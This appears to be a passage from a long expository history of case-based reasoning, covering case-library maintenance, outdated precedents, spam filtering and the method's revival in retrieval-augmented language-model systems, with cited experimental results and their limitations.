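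Minton's formula could do more damage to the same library. If clients seldom ask about large houses, case A will save little time, and the formula may pick it for deletion first. Smyth and Keane therefore proposed a combined policy, footprint-utility deletion, which uses competence to choose which class to delete from and the formula only to choose between cases within that class.

Smyth and Keane tested four policies for deleting cases on a program that valued residential property. The program started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 target problems. As it worked through those problems, it stored new cases until it had 75, after which it had to delete one before adding another. They then repeated the test with caps from 5 to 95 cases.

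| Deletion policy | Final competence, cap of 75 | Competence, cap just over 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint | 100% | about 90% |
| Footprint-utility | 100% | about 90% |
| Random | 86% | about 60% |
| Utility | 80% | about 60% |

Utility deletion did worse than deleting cases at random. A likely reason is that isolated cases are rarely used, so the formula tends to select for deletion the cases that no other case can replace.

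The 100% result came from a fairly easy test. Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal, 5 were auxiliary and 25 were support cases in seven groups. The pivotal cases plus one from each group, 27 in all, were enough to solve every problem, so with a cap of 75 the program had plenty of cases it could safely delete. The results with a cap of about 25 are better evidence, because the policies had to choose well at that size. But both experiments used the same small property program, and they measured competence but not how much time the deletions saved.

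Smyth and Keane acknowledged that footprint deletion also depends on the stored cases being a good sample of future problems. If the estate agent starts selling farms, a library that can be used to value all five of its own cases may still be useless for the new business. The same calculation would give full competence for a medical library with no cases of a rare but deadly disease.

### Building a library up from nothing

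Zhu and Yang (1999), in *Remembering to Add*, instead start with an empty library and repeatedly add whichever case covers the most problems not yet covered. In the property example, their method might choose A, which covers two houses, then D, which covers both flats, and then B, which covers the remaining house. The result is again a footprint of three cases.

Finding the best library of a given size is computationally very hard. But Yang and Zhu (2001) prove in *A Case-Addition Policy for Case-Base Maintenance* that this simple method always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage possible with the same number of cases.

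To see why, suppose the best library of k cases covers 100 problems. If the new library covers only 40 so far, at least 60 of those 100 problems are still uncovered. The k best cases cover all 60 between them, so at least one of those cases must cover 60/k or more. The method always adds a case that is at least that good. Each addition therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after k additions the gap is at most

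100 × (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

This is always less than 37, so the new library covers more than 63 problems. The guarantee compares the new library only with the best library of the same size. If the best ten cases cover half of all problems, the new library of ten might cover less than a third.

Yang and Zhu tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With four discs and three pegs there are 81 arrangements, and each of the 6,561 pairs of starting and finishing arrangements is a problem. A stored solution covered another problem if adapting it added at most two moves. Two hundred randomly chosen cases covered 86% of the problems. The addition method covered 90% with only 20 cases and all of them with 58.

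Case addition also achieved better coverage than Yang and Zhu's implementation of footprint deletion, but Yang and Zhu did not claim that it would be better on average in other fields. Coverage was also unusually easy to measure for the puzzle, because they could list every possible problem. A help desk can't do that, so it would have to estimate coverage from past calls, and the estimate's accuracy would depend on how representative those calls were.

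### The same coverage, but more work

A case covers a problem whether it needs one small change or only just stays within the limit on adaptation. In *Remembering Why to Remember*, Leake and Wilson (2000) show that choosing cases by coverage can therefore lead to a poor choice even between libraries of the same size and competence. In their example, the case with the widest coverage is further from most problems than a slightly narrower one. A third case covers the problems the narrower one misses, so the library could use either without losing competence. A method that maximizes coverage picks the wider case first, and the program must then do extra adaptation on most problems.

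They proposed scoring each case by the work it saves, which they called its relative performance:

RP(c) = Σₚ [1 − cost(c, p) / max cost(c″, p)]

The sum is over the problems p that case c covers, and the maximum is over the other cases c″ that can solve p. If c can solve a problem in two adaptation steps and the worst alternative takes ten, that problem adds 1 − 2/10 = 0.8 to the sum.

Leake and Wilson tested the relative performance score on a simulated transport network with three cities. Ranking cases by coverage kept 204 of the 1,000 stored routes, with an average adaptation effort of 3.19. Ranking them by relative performance kept 284 and reduced the average to 2.87. Adaptation effort was 10% lower, but the library was 39% larger, so some of the improvement may have come from having more routes to choose from.

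A later test removed that advantage by reducing both libraries to the same size. It also concentrated 95% of requests in one or two of the cities, because real demand is often uneven. Relative performance now required less adaptation in all but one comparison. But Leake and Wilson had adjusted its score to give extra weight to routes in the busy areas, while the coverage method had no information about demand. The test therefore supports taking demand into account more strongly than it supports the score itself. A library tuned to busy areas may also lose rare cases, which would be acceptable for bus routes but not for medical emergencies.

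### Duplicates and contradictions

None of these methods checked whether the cases were correct. Kirsti Racine and Qiang Yang, who also worked on the addition method, raised this objection to footprint deletion. The method can also protect mistakes. If a clerk enters a house's floor area as 1,200 square metres instead of 120, the record may be so unlike the others that no other case can be adapted to solve it. The program will then class it as pivotal and delete it last.

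Racine and Yang, in *On the Consistency Management of Large Case Bases*, divide inconsistencies into those within a case and those between cases. A car's record that lists a manual gearbox contradicts itself if that model was sold only as an automatic. An improbably high mileage is suspicious but not contradictory, so the system should warn the user without rejecting the record.

Contradictions between cases are harder to interpret. In one example, two records describe Hondas with the same engine and fluctuating power. One recommends replacing a valve, while the other warns the mechanic not to touch the car. The warning applies to cars from a particular year that had a dangerous leak, but nobody recorded the year. A program can detect this conflict only if someone has encoded the fact that replacing a valve involves touching the car.

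Sometimes two conflicting cases are both right. For example, one record of an overheated Toyota recommends adding coolant, and another recommends doing nothing. The first driver consulted the system after the engine had cooled, but the second engine was still hot and could have sprayed coolant at anyone who opened it. Deleting either record would be a mistake, because the library needs a feature for the time since the engine overheated. ISAC had the same difficulty with controllers' workload.

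Many company libraries consisted of ordinary text, which made such checks harder. Racine and Yang, in *Maintaining Unstructured Case Bases*, let experts list word combinations that should not occur, such as "laser printer" with "black ribbon", and flagged any case that contained a listed combination. This was easier than writing a full set of rules, but it could catch only mistakes the experts had anticipated. Racine and Yang left experiments on detecting contradictions to future work.

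*Redundancy Detection in Semistructured Case Bases* tested a program for finding duplicate cases. The program extracted important words from each case, then looked more closely at cases that shared at least 80% of them. Five people entered 210 cases about cable television faults, of which 103 were redundant. The program found 97 of these, or 94%, but also flagged 20 cases that were not redundant. All the cases came from one source, so duplicates written by authors with different vocabularies might have been harder to find.

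If the program had deleted every case it flagged, it would have lost 20 of the 107 useful ones. Racine and Yang instead had it show both cases to the user, who could delete one, edit them or ignore the warning. Even when a match is correct, the user still has to decide which case to keep. A short case may seem to make a longer one unnecessary, but the short one may be out of date, or the longer one's extra detail may help a beginner.

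### Mistakes that the library copies

A case-based system can also add errors to its own library. Wilson and Leake report in *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* (2001) that most systems stored a new case every time they adapted an old one, without checking what the library already contained. If the adapted solution is wrong and nobody tests it, the program will later retrieve it as if it had been tested.

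Suppose the estate agent's program overvalues a house by £20,000 and stores the estimate as a price. The next house on the street closely matches that record, so the program overvalues it too. The library now has two records that agree only because the second repeats the first one's error, and a search for contradictions will find nothing wrong. If the agent then adds the true sale price of a third house, that record may look wrong because it disagrees with the other two.

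Even a low error rate can compound this way. If each adaptation has an independent 95% chance of being right, a solution ten adaptations away from a tested case has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of containing no error. The program can limit the damage by recording each case's provenance, meaning its source and the cases it was derived from. An agent who discovers the first inflated price can then find the valuations based on it, which would stay wrong if only the original were corrected.

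Lockheed's oven tests kept most such errors out of CLAVIER. A system that receives feedback like this can use it to remove bad cases automatically. Wilson and Leake describe a method by Portinale, Torasso and Tavano that deletes cases with more failed adaptations than successful ones, as well as cases that go unused for too long. Deleting cases was safer in their system than it would be in a pure case-based reasoner, because theirs could also solve problems from a model, without any cases.

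In other systems, an expert reviewed new cases before they entered the library. Support staff could enter new cases in HOMER, a help-desk system that Göker and Roth-Berghofer described in 1999, but a case-base administrator checked them for redundancy and inconsistency before adding them to the central library. Compaq's auditors had a similar job, though a case could already be in use by the time they saw it. Holding cases back for review stops unreviewed errors from spreading, but staff must wait for solutions that may be correct and urgently needed.

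The quality of such a review depends on the information the expert has. An administrator can notice that two cases recommend opposite repairs, but may not know which repair worked unless someone has called the customer back. A case that was right when reviewed can also become wrong when products, prices or rules change.

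## 1995 to 2010: cases that went out of date

Suppose a taxi firm stores the routes its drivers have taken, and a program plans each new trip by adapting the most similar one. If the city closes a bridge, the right answer to an old problem changes. If a housing estate opens outside town, the mix of problems changes, because customers ask for trips unlike any the firm has stored. If the firm now wants the cheapest routes instead of the fastest, its goal has changed, even though the roads and customers are the same.

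A closed bridge or a new goal makes some stored cases stale: they were right when stored but no longer hold. The housing estate makes no route stale, but the library has no cases for it. In ICONS, some stored cases became stale, as with the closed bridge, whenever bacteria became resistant to an antibiotic.

### Two conditions that can fail separately

Leake and Wilson (1999) proposed measuring such changes while a system is in use. Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, which they called problem-solution regularity, and that new problems resemble the stored ones, which they called problem-distribution regularity.

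Wilson's doctoral thesis, *Case-Base Maintenance* (2001), sets out the formulas. For each target problem p, let C(p) be the stored cases that the similarity measure ranks closest. Let R(p) be the cases that would really have been most useful, within a tolerance ε. Usefulness might mean how quickly the program can adapt the solution. Over a sequence of n problems,

problem-solution regularity = (1/n) Σₚ |C(p) ∩ R(p)| / |C(p)|

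problem-distribution regularity = (1/n) × (number of problems with a stored case closer than δ)

The people running the system choose ε and δ. If only one case ranks closest, the fraction in the first formula is 1 when that case is also among the most useful, and 0 otherwise. Here are invented results for ten of the taxi firm's trips in each of three months.

| Month | What changed | Closest route was also the most useful | A stored route was close enough | Problem-solution regularity | Problem-distribution regularity |
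|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | nothing | 9 trips | 9 trips | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| April | bridge closed | 4 trips | 9 trips | **0.4** | 0.9 |
| May | bridge reopened, housing estate opened | 9 trips | 3 trips | 0.9 | **0.3** |

In April the library still holds a similar route for almost every trip, but many of those routes cross the closed bridge. A less similar route over another bridge would be easier to adapt. In May the most similar route is usually still the best available, but it may end miles from the new estate.

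A single score of 0.4 might only mean that the similarity measure was always poor, but the fall from 0.9 shows that something has changed. Trends also help the firm choose a response. If problem-distribution regularity is low but rising, the trips that the program stores every day are already supplying the missing cases. If it is low and flat, the firm should look for more cases.

Problem-solution regularity compares the retrieved case with the best case in the library, not with the correct answer, so it can miss errors that all the cases share. If every stored route crossed the closed bridge, they might all need the same detour. The closest route would then still be the most useful one, and the score could stay at 0.9 although no route in the library worked. The firm would therefore also have to count ordinary errors. The score also cannot show whether a fall comes from a closed bridge or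 a change of goal. If the firm starts to prefer cheap routes, different cases become the most useful ones, and the score may fall even though every road is open.

Problem-distribution regularity is also easier to measure than problem-solution regularity. It takes almost no extra computation, since the program already calculates how close the nearest case is. Measuring problem-solution regularity requires identifying the case that should have been retrieved, and a program that could do that easily would have retrieved that case in the first place. ROBBIE, a program by Susan Fox and David Leake, partly solved this by searching again after it had solved a problem, this time for the stored solution closest to the finished one. This doesn't work when the solution is a single number. Wilson points out that a program that misjudges the price of carrots should not then treat carrots as similar to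 a light bulb that happens to cost the right amount. Problem-distribution regularity, the easier measure to monitor, can therefore stay high while the stored solutions go out of date.

### Correcting old cases when they come up

Leake and Wilson also studied how a program should respond once it has found a trend. Their program CBMatrix advised scientists on how to store large systems of equations so that a computer could solve them quickly. When a scientist bought a new computer, advice based on the old one could become wrong, so CBMatrix compared predicted speeds with actual speeds. If its predictions were consistently 20% too low, it added a rule that raised the prediction of each old case when retrieving it. It did not react to a single surprising result, which might only mean that the machine was busy with other work.

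Correcting cases only when they are retrieved spares the program from updating cases that nobody uses. If the program leaves the stored records alone and applies the correction rule at each retrieval, people can also withdraw a mistaken rule without repairing the library. If it overwrites the records, it has to mark which ones it has changed, or it may correct the same case twice.

Wilson tested this kind of correction on data about 1,302 American colleges. The program predicted a college's tuition fees from those of a similar college. He had only one year of data, so he simulated later years by adding inflation with some random variation. When the errors built up in one direction, the program fitted a straight line to them and adjusted the fees it retrieved. The table gives average errors from a typical trial, with 2% inflation over 15 years and five queries a year.

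| | Queries about random colleges | Queries about similar colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases only | 18% | 18% |
| Storing new cases | 17% | 13% |
| Correcting old cases for the trend | 14% | 14% |
| Both | 14% | **12%** |

When the queries were random, storing new cases hardly helped, presumably because the closest match to the next query was usually still an old case. Storing cases helped more when the queries all concerned similar colleges, because the program soon accumulated up-to-date cases that were close matches for later queries. The trend correction helped in both situations, and its results varied less between trials.

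But this is close to the easiest kind of change for a program to handle. The simulated inflation was gradual and affected all the colleges, so a straight line could fit it well. A bridge closure would be harder because it can happen overnight and affects only the routes that cross the bridge.

### When courts change their minds

Outdated cases are even harder to handle in law, because a court can abandon a rule without mentioning most of the precedents that relied on it, and those precedents remain accurate records of what earlier courts decided. HYPO and CATO ignored dates. Donald Berman, a lawyer, and Carole Hafner, a computer scientist, criticized this approach in 1995. In *Special Issue in Memory of Carole Hafner*, Bench-Capon summarizes their argument that such programs treat precedents as a set, although precedents arrive in a sequence and their order may influence the resulting doctrine.

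Berman and Hafner's main example was a series of New York decisions about disputes that crossed a border. For example, if New Yorkers drive to Ontario and crash there, the court must decide whether New York or Ontario law applies. Under the territorial rule, the court used the law of the place where the accident happened, while under the centre-of-gravity rule it used the law of the place most closely connected to the dispute. *Hardness of Case-Based Decisions* (Zheng, Grossi and Verheij, 2021) lists the decisions.

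| Year | Case | Kind of claim | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | *Smith v. Clute* | tort | territorial |
| 1945 | *Kerfoot v. Kelley* | tort | territorial |
| 1954 | *Auten v. Auten* | contract | centre of gravity |
| 1959 | *Kaufman v. American Youth Hostels* | tort | territorial |
| 1961 | *Haag v. Barnes* | contract | centre of gravity |
| 1961 | *Kilberg v. Northeast Airlines* | tort | territorial, except for damages |
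| 1963 | *Babcock v. Jackson* | tort | **centre of gravity** |

*Babcock* established the centre-of-gravity rule for torts. Yet in 1964, three of the five tort precedents in the table still supported the territorial rule in full. A program that followed the majority of similar cases would have applied the rule the court had just abandoned.

Berman and Hafner identified five warning signs that a precedent is weakening:

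1. Courts begin to give more weight to a competing purpose in general, as they did in the contract cases *Auten* and *Haag*.
2. A court makes an exception to the old rule, as in *Kilberg*.
3. A court rejects the reasoning of an older case even though the facts differ significantly, as *Babcock* did with *Kaufman*.
4. Later decisions imply that an older case would now come out differently, although no court has overruled it. *Kerfoot* is an example.
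5. A court explicitly overrules the older case, which seldom happens.

A similarity measure could easily miss the earliest of these signs, because *Auten* concerned a child support agreement and a program looking for car accidents would have had little reason to retrieve it. Zheng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they formalized how hard it was to decide a tort case from each year's precedents. By their measure, the choice of rule for torts was as easy in 1959 as in 1938, and became harder only with *Kilberg* in 1961. To represent *Babcock*'s effect, they had to rank it above the other cases by hand as a landmark. The series was also put together in hindsight, since nobody in 1954 knew which of that year's contract decisions would matter to accident victims nine years later.

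Edwina Rissland, who had built HYPO with Ashley, and Timur Friedman tried in the same year to detect a shift automatically. Their program took court decisions in date order and learned a decision tree, a series of questions about the facts of a case that leads to an outcome. As new decisions arrived, it learned a new tree and measured how much its structure differed from earlier ones, since the tree should change little if the concept was stable. They applied the method to decisions on whether debtors in bankruptcy had proposed their repayment plans in "good faith", and reported that it could detect a real change in how courts treated that requirement.

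The trees also give some idea of what has changed. Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Accommodating Change*, reduce Rissland and Friedman's changes to four types. A concept can become broader or narrower, a fact can gain or lose priority, or a fact can begin to favour the other side. But one unusual case can change the shape of a tree learned from a few decisions, so an alarm early in a series is weaker evidence of change than a later one.

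A program can also detect changes only in facts that somebody has recorded. American police may search a car without a warrant in some circumstances. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues note that the Supreme Court's original 1925 decision on this did not discuss privacy. By 1976, people's lower expectation of privacy in a car was an established consideration. Anyone who had coded the early decisions as they came out would have had no reason to include a privacy factor, and to add one later, someone would have to reread those decisions.

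### Spam filters and opponents who adapt

Spammers change their messages to get past filters. In the mid-2000s Sarah Jane Delany, Pádraig Cunningham and colleagues in Dublin built a case-based filter called ECUE to keep up with these changes. Its cases were emails a user had received, each labelled as spam or legitimate and described by its words and other features. ECUE classified a new email by its most similar cases and labelled it spam only if those cases agreed, because losing a legitimate email is usually worse than seeing an unwanted one.

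The email filter ECUE regularly added emails it had misclassified to its case base, once the user had corrected them. Less often, it used recent emails to select a new set of features and rebuilt the case base with those features. Adding cases reduced errors compared with leaving the filter unchanged, and re-selecting the features reduced them further. In a 2006 comparison, this kind of maintenance was also more effective than several ensemble methods, which combine the votes of multiple classifiers.

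Re-selecting features matters because a new case helps little if the filter cannot represent what is new about it. If spammers start to write "m0rtgage" with a zero and that string isn't among the filter's features, the filter can store a hundred such emails without learning to recognize the word. Richter had advised developers to keep knowledge out of the vocabulary because the vocabulary was very hard to change. ECUE could change its vocabulary of features automatically because its users supplied a steady stream of correct labels. Lawyers get new decisions far more slowly and have to interpret them before they can label anything.

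The method depends on users noticing the mistakes. They see the spam that reaches their inbox, but may never check the spam folder for legitimate messages.

### Why not just prefer recent cases?

A much simpler remedy is to delete cases after a fixed time or give newer ones priority. This needs no trend analysis or labels, and some systems already replaced old cases to keep searches fast. It would have worked for a New York accident in 1964, when the latest tort precedent was *Babcock*, but it would have given no warning in 1960, when the latest was *Kaufman*.

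The larger drawback is the loss of good cases. Suppose a library has grown by ten cases a year for ten years, and a rule change two years ago made one in five of the older cases stale. If the owner keeps only the last two years, the program loses 16 stale cases and 64 that still hold. A longer window would save more of the good cases, but it would also keep stale ones for longer after the next change.

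In law the ratio can be far worse. From 1966 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, could overrule its own decisions. According to Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues, it did so fewer than 20 times in the next 40 years, while hearing 80 or 90 cases a year, or more than 3,000 in total. Berman and Hafner showed that courts also weaken precedents in less visible ways, but age alone is a poor sign that a precedent has lost its force.

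Some problems are also seasonal. Wilson examined just over a year of visits to Indiana University's web pages and found that students read the pages on academic requirements heavily in the autumn and seldom in the summer. Broderbund's help desk had a rush of calls after Christmas. A help desk that deleted everything older than six months would lose last winter's solutions before it needed them again.

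Marcos Salganicoff proposed a more selective method in 1997. His program switched off an old case only when similar new ones were available, and could switch it on again if later evidence supported it. For the taxi firm, new trips over another bridge would replace the old routes over the closed one, while routes elsewhere in the city would stay in use however old they were. Once the closed bridge reopened and drivers crossed it again, the old routes could return. This method avoids much of the waste, but it depends on the similarity measure to determine which old cases the new ones replace. In the earlier example of the overheated Toyotas, the advice for a hot engine could replace the advice for a cool one just because it was newer.

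### Tracing the cases that depend on a stale one

None of these methods deals with copies of a stale case's solution. If a program has adapted the case several times, the old solution survives in other records that may look more recent. Leake studied how to use provenance to address this problem, with Matthew Whitehead in 2007 and Scott Dial in 2008, and chaired a workshop on the subject in 2010. ICCBR's *Workshop Proceedings* (2010) also include in provenance the circumstances in which a system acquired a case and the steps that produced it.

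Take an invented program that advises on fire safety.

| Case | Derived from | What it reused |
|---|---|---|
| A: small flat | a fire officer's advice | – |
| B: large flat | A | type of smoke alarm |
| C: shop | B | type of smoke alarm |
| D: office | A | width of the exits |

If new regulations ban that type of alarm, the program can follow the links from A to B and from B to C, and either correct all three cases or flag them for an expert. It can leave D unchanged because it recorded which part of A each case reused. If it had stored only the names of the parent cases, it would have had to treat D as suspect too.

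Feedback on a case can also expose a problem with the adaptation that produced it. If an inspector rejects the alarm in the shop but accepts it in both flats, the adaptation from a home to a shop is probably at fault. The program should then check other cases that it produced with the same adaptation rule. Leake and Dial's method used such feedback to revise confidence in the adaptations as well as in the cases.

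Deleting cases to keep a library small can break provenance. If the program deletes B because other cases cover the same problems, it loses the link between A and C unless it keeps a record of B's place in the chain. Without that link, a search from A would no longer find C, which would still recommend the banned alarm.

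## The return of retrieval with language models

Building and maintaining a case-based reasoner is still hard. In *Challenges and Support Potentials in the Development of Case-Based Reasoning Applications*, Grewenig, Zeyen and colleagues surveyed CBR specialists in early 2026 about which steps are difficult for domain experts without training in knowledge engineering. Of the 22 who replied, 77% rated capturing adaptation knowledge as difficult, and 68% said the same of designing similarity measures. The 15 who had built applications with such experts most often mentioned difficulty agreeing on a common vocabulary. Most of the 22 were academics who still work on CBR, so the survey can't show why other people gave it up. But developers were already struggling with all three tasks in the 1990s.

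People had to redo this work in each new field, so the method only suited problems narrow enough to describe by hand. Bergmann, Brand and colleagues, in *EXAR*, call these "well-defined, bounded problem spaces". A steel mill, for example, has a limited number of vehicles and loading bays, while a patient's treatment can depend on almost anything.

Statistical learning avoided much of the manual work wherever examples were plentiful. A neural network adjusts its parameters until its predictions fit the training examples, and in the process develops its own features and weights. It also does most of its computing in advance, whereas a nearest-neighbour program compares cases every time someone asks a question. CBR developers kept their libraries small partly for this reason. In *A Case-Based Persistent Memory for a Large Language Model*, Watson (2024) writes that CBR "has never really thought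 big". He recalls that a typical system of the 1990s might have a dozen or a hundred cases, and that libraries of a million did not appear until the 2010s.

CBR's use of small case libraries suited Lockheed, which had only a few dozen autoclave loads on record, but it became a handicap once companies had millions of digital records and the computing power to train on them. By 2020 CBR researchers were adopting neural networks, and Leake and Crandall argued in *On Bringing Case-Based Reasoning Methodology to Deep Learning* that deep learning could also benefit from CBR methods.

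### From passages to examples to experience

Retrieval returned because language models that hold their knowledge in their parameters are expensive to update, and their answers are difficult to trace to a source. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) gives a short history of attempts to solve these problems with outside text. One of them, kNN-LM, used the same nearest-neighbour method as most case-based reasoners. It stored stretches of text along with the word that followed each one, found the stretches most like the current text, and combined their next words with the model's prediction.

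The name "retrieval-augmented generation" (RAG) comes from a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, whose system retrieved passages from Wikipedia and generated answers from them. A later system, RETRO, showed that a model with a large external collection could match models with more parameters. Another, Atlas, let people update the collection without retraining the generator. According to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), RAG is now the default for businesses that want a model to answer questions about their own documents. It warns that RAG moves the reliability problem to the retriever, because a model given the wrong passage will "faithfully quote" it.

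Wikipedia passages are not cases, but developers soon began to retrieve solved problems as well. Language models can pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. At first, people typically used the same examples for every question. Medprompt, a method from Microsoft for answering medical exam questions, chose them afresh each time. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, describe how it worked:

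1. GPT-4 generated an explanation for each question in a collection with known answers. The developers discarded any explanation that led to the wrong answer.
2. For a new question, Medprompt retrieved the stored questions with the closest embeddings and put them in the prompt with their explanations and answers.
3. The model answered several times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt took the majority answer.

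GPT-4 Turbo scored 81.4% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with an ordinary five-example prompt, and 90.2% with Medprompt. Some of that gain came from Medprompt's explanations and voting. Still, each stored example contained a problem, a line of reasoning and a checked solution, much like a case in CASEY.

Later systems stored their own experience. Yin and Leake presented a simple version called PRIM in *Capturing LLM Cases for RAG Reuse* (August 2026). PRIM saves each question, the model's answer and whether the answer was right. If the answer was wrong, PRIM also prompts the model to explain the mistake and saves the explanation. When a new question arrives, PRIM retrieves the closest earlier one.

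Yin and Leake tested PRIM with six models on exam questions in history, science and mathematics. The best result was in mathematics, where phi-4 went from 78.8% to 90.9%. Llama-3.1-70B barely changed in the same subject (82.3% to 82.5%), and GPT-3.5 got worse in science (66.9% to 64.3%). Only four of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Conditions were also favourable, because PRIM always received correct feedback immediately and some history questions were about the same passage.

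### The case for the old methods

Many CBR researchers see these systems as partial versions of their own. Watson has argued since 1999 that CBR is a methodology whose steps can be carried out with any technique. By that definition, retrieval can use embeddings or weighted features. Marom's *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) likewise treats RAG as a way to carry out the retrieve and reuse steps.

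If that is right, methods for the rest of the cycle may be useful too. Sixteen researchers made this argument in a manifesto, *Case-Based Reasoning Meets Large Language Models* (Bach, Bergmann and colleagues, 2025). Language models are flexible and have broad general knowledge, but they have trouble with accuracy, explanation and memory. Case-based reasoners are good at recalling experience, but acquiring their knowledge takes a lot of work. The manifesto proposes combining the two so each makes up for the other's weaknesses.

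*Levels of AI Memory* (Floyd, Leake and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same authors, develops the point about memory. A system that stores its own experience needs ways to forget, and the paper recommends methods from the CBR literature, including Smyth and Keane's deletion policy. EXAR goes further and treats CBR and RAG as two fixed sequences of steps that a more general system could rearrange to suit each problem. Every item in its memory would have a confidence score and a record of its source. But EXAR is a design without experimental results, and Bergmann and colleagues list keeping the memory relevant and resolving conflicts between sources as open problems.

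These researchers have an interest in their field's continued relevance, so experiments are better evidence than proposals. In *Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, McConomy, Bond and colleagues gave three models 87 descriptions of how AI systems can cause harm and asked which applied to ten fictional projects in the property industry. In one version, the models ranked the descriptions. In another, they had to check each condition of a description against quoted evidence from the project, much as CASEY checked the differences between Mary and Oprah. An expert had already chosen the five most applicable descriptions for each project.

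With the checking procedure, the share of the expert's choices that appeared in the model's top ten rose from 53% to 83% for Grok but fell from 50% to 45% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 ran out of space before producing a usable answer in any of its 30 runs. Given these mixed results, a developer can't assume that a CBR procedure will help a particular model. The expert was the study's lead author, although he made his choices before seeing any output. McConomy and colleagues also mention related work in which an expert repeatedly corrected such a system. By the second round, the most common error was that the expert and the system each overadjusted to the other.

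### The case against

A sceptic can reply that CBR offers solutions to problems that language models no longer have. A language model can rewrite a program without the handwritten specialists that Déjà Vu needed. Embedding models learn similarity from text, so nobody has to choose weights. A prompt can now hold hundreds or thousands of examples, which makes it less important to pick the right one. A model trained on much of the world's published text may not need an example at all.

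Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, tested the last of these claims by asking models to make up and solve similar problems before solving the real one. They compared this with retrieving solved problems from a labelled collection. The table shows the percentage of school mathematics problems that four OpenAI models solved, ordered from weakest to strongest.

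| Model | Step-by-step reasoning, no examples | Retrieved examples | Self-generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 2% | **3%** | 2% |
| text-davinci-001 | 6% | **11%** | 9% |
| text-davinci-002 | 22% | 47% | **48%** |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% | 57% | **61%** |

The strongest model did better with examples it had generated than with real ones, although nobody had checked that the generated ones were correct. Retrieval also helped it much less than it helped text-davinci-002. *Relevant or Random* (2024) then questioned whether similarity mattered. On the same kind of mathematics problem, self-generated examples about biology worked slightly better than relevant ones. The correctness of the examples mattered most.

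Nori and colleagues found that a newer model made even Medprompt unnecessary for most of their tests. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 96.0% on MedQA with no examples, and adding five examples lowered its score. They suggested that giving examples may no longer be an effective way to steer such models. For questions of this kind, the argument is stronger now because models have improved greatly since 2024.

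Longer prompts weaken the case for retrieval in another way. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that choosing similar examples helped a great deal when the prompt held only a few, but helped less as they added more. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports that replacing random examples with retrieved ones cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. This drop occurred in settings where examples already did worse than plain step-by-step reasoning, and the retrieved examples were much longer than the random ones. The paper attributes the drop to the added length and to models being distracted from the target problem.

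This evidence is strong for exam questions and school mathematics, where the required knowledge is public and rarely changes. It is much weaker for questions about a hospital's current drug-resistance figures or the result of last week's autoclave load, which earlier training could not supply. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) found a similar divide using 250 questions about nuclear fusion. Retrieval raised the average score of Gemma 4, a smaller model, from 34.7 to 48.5, but helped the more capable GPT-5.4 much less. Retrieval helped where it filled a gap in the model's knowledge. A stronger model has fewer gaps in published science, but it can still lack a company's private records.

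Mismatches between examples and new problems also appear in the sceptic's evidence. Yasunaga and colleagues examined 50 problems that the models got wrong with self-generated examples. In 28 of them, the examples were relevant and correct, but the model still failed, often because the new problem was harder than the examples or because the model followed one of them too closely. Older case-based reasoning systems had the same difficulty with cases retrieved from a library.

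### What two differences predict

Unlike most case-based reasoners, language models can answer without any case and adapt a solution without written rules. These differences affect all three of the old failures.

For similarity mismatch, the ability to answer without a case means that retrieval can do net harm. Let *a* be a model's accuracy without retrieval, *g* its accuracy with a useful record, *b* its accuracy with a misleading one, and *m* the share of questions for which it gets a misleading one. If all questions are equally hard and *g* is greater than *b*, retrieval improves accuracy only when

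(1 − m)g + mb > a, or m < (g − a) / (g − b)

A pure case-based reasoner has an *a* of zero, so even poor retrieval is better than none. Suppose that *g* is 95% and *b* is 50%. A model that scores 60% unaided benefits as long as fewer than 78% of its retrievals are misleading. For a model that scores 90% unaided, the limit is 11%. A better model therefore needs better retrieval, unless it is also better at ignoring misleading records. If the 90% model's *b* rises to 80%, its limit rises to 33%. Weak models may have a low *b* as well as a low *a*. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that retrieval helped overall, but that smaller models sometimes did worse when given additional records that were noisy or poorly matched.

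Because a language model can adapt cases without fixed rules, it should avoid one kind of mismatch, in which the most similar case is one the system can't adapt. In the steel-mill example, the most similar program was useless only because the system had no rule for changing speeds. But missing rules also protected users, because Déjà Vu and CASEY both rejected cases they couldn't adapt. A language model can produce a fluent answer from almost any record, so a mismatch is more likely to lead to a plausible wrong answer than to no answer.

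Growth of the case library should cause less trouble in some respects. Modern search software finds similar embeddings quickly by accepting approximate matches, so swamping in its original sense should matter less, although the model still has to process whatever the search returns. Deleting a case is also less dangerous if the model can solve the problem without it, as PRODIGY/EBL could after losing a rule. However, cases that contain private or unusual facts remain as irreplaceable as Smyth and Keane's pivotal cases.

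Copied errors could become a worse problem. An agent that can adapt any record can also store a new one after every task, whether or not the result was right. Some older systems deleted cases that they repeatedly failed to adapt, but an agent that almost always produces some adaptation would rarely detect bad cases this way. Agents would depend more on outside feedback, such as a failed software test or an inspector's report.

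A model's general knowledge can help or hurt when retrieved cases are out of date. If the model learned in training that a type of smoke alarm is now illegal, it may flag an old fire-safety case that recommends one. But that knowledge also goes out of date, and nobody can correct it by editing a record. If the ban came after training, the model may accept the old case, or even discount a newer document that contradicts it.

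A model can also update an old solution if it retrieves both the case and the new regulation, so nobody has to write a correction rule like the one Wilson wrote for college fees. The search has to find the regulation, which may not resemble the user's question, and the records have to show whether the case or the regulation is newer.

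## Similarity search and reuse in language-model systems

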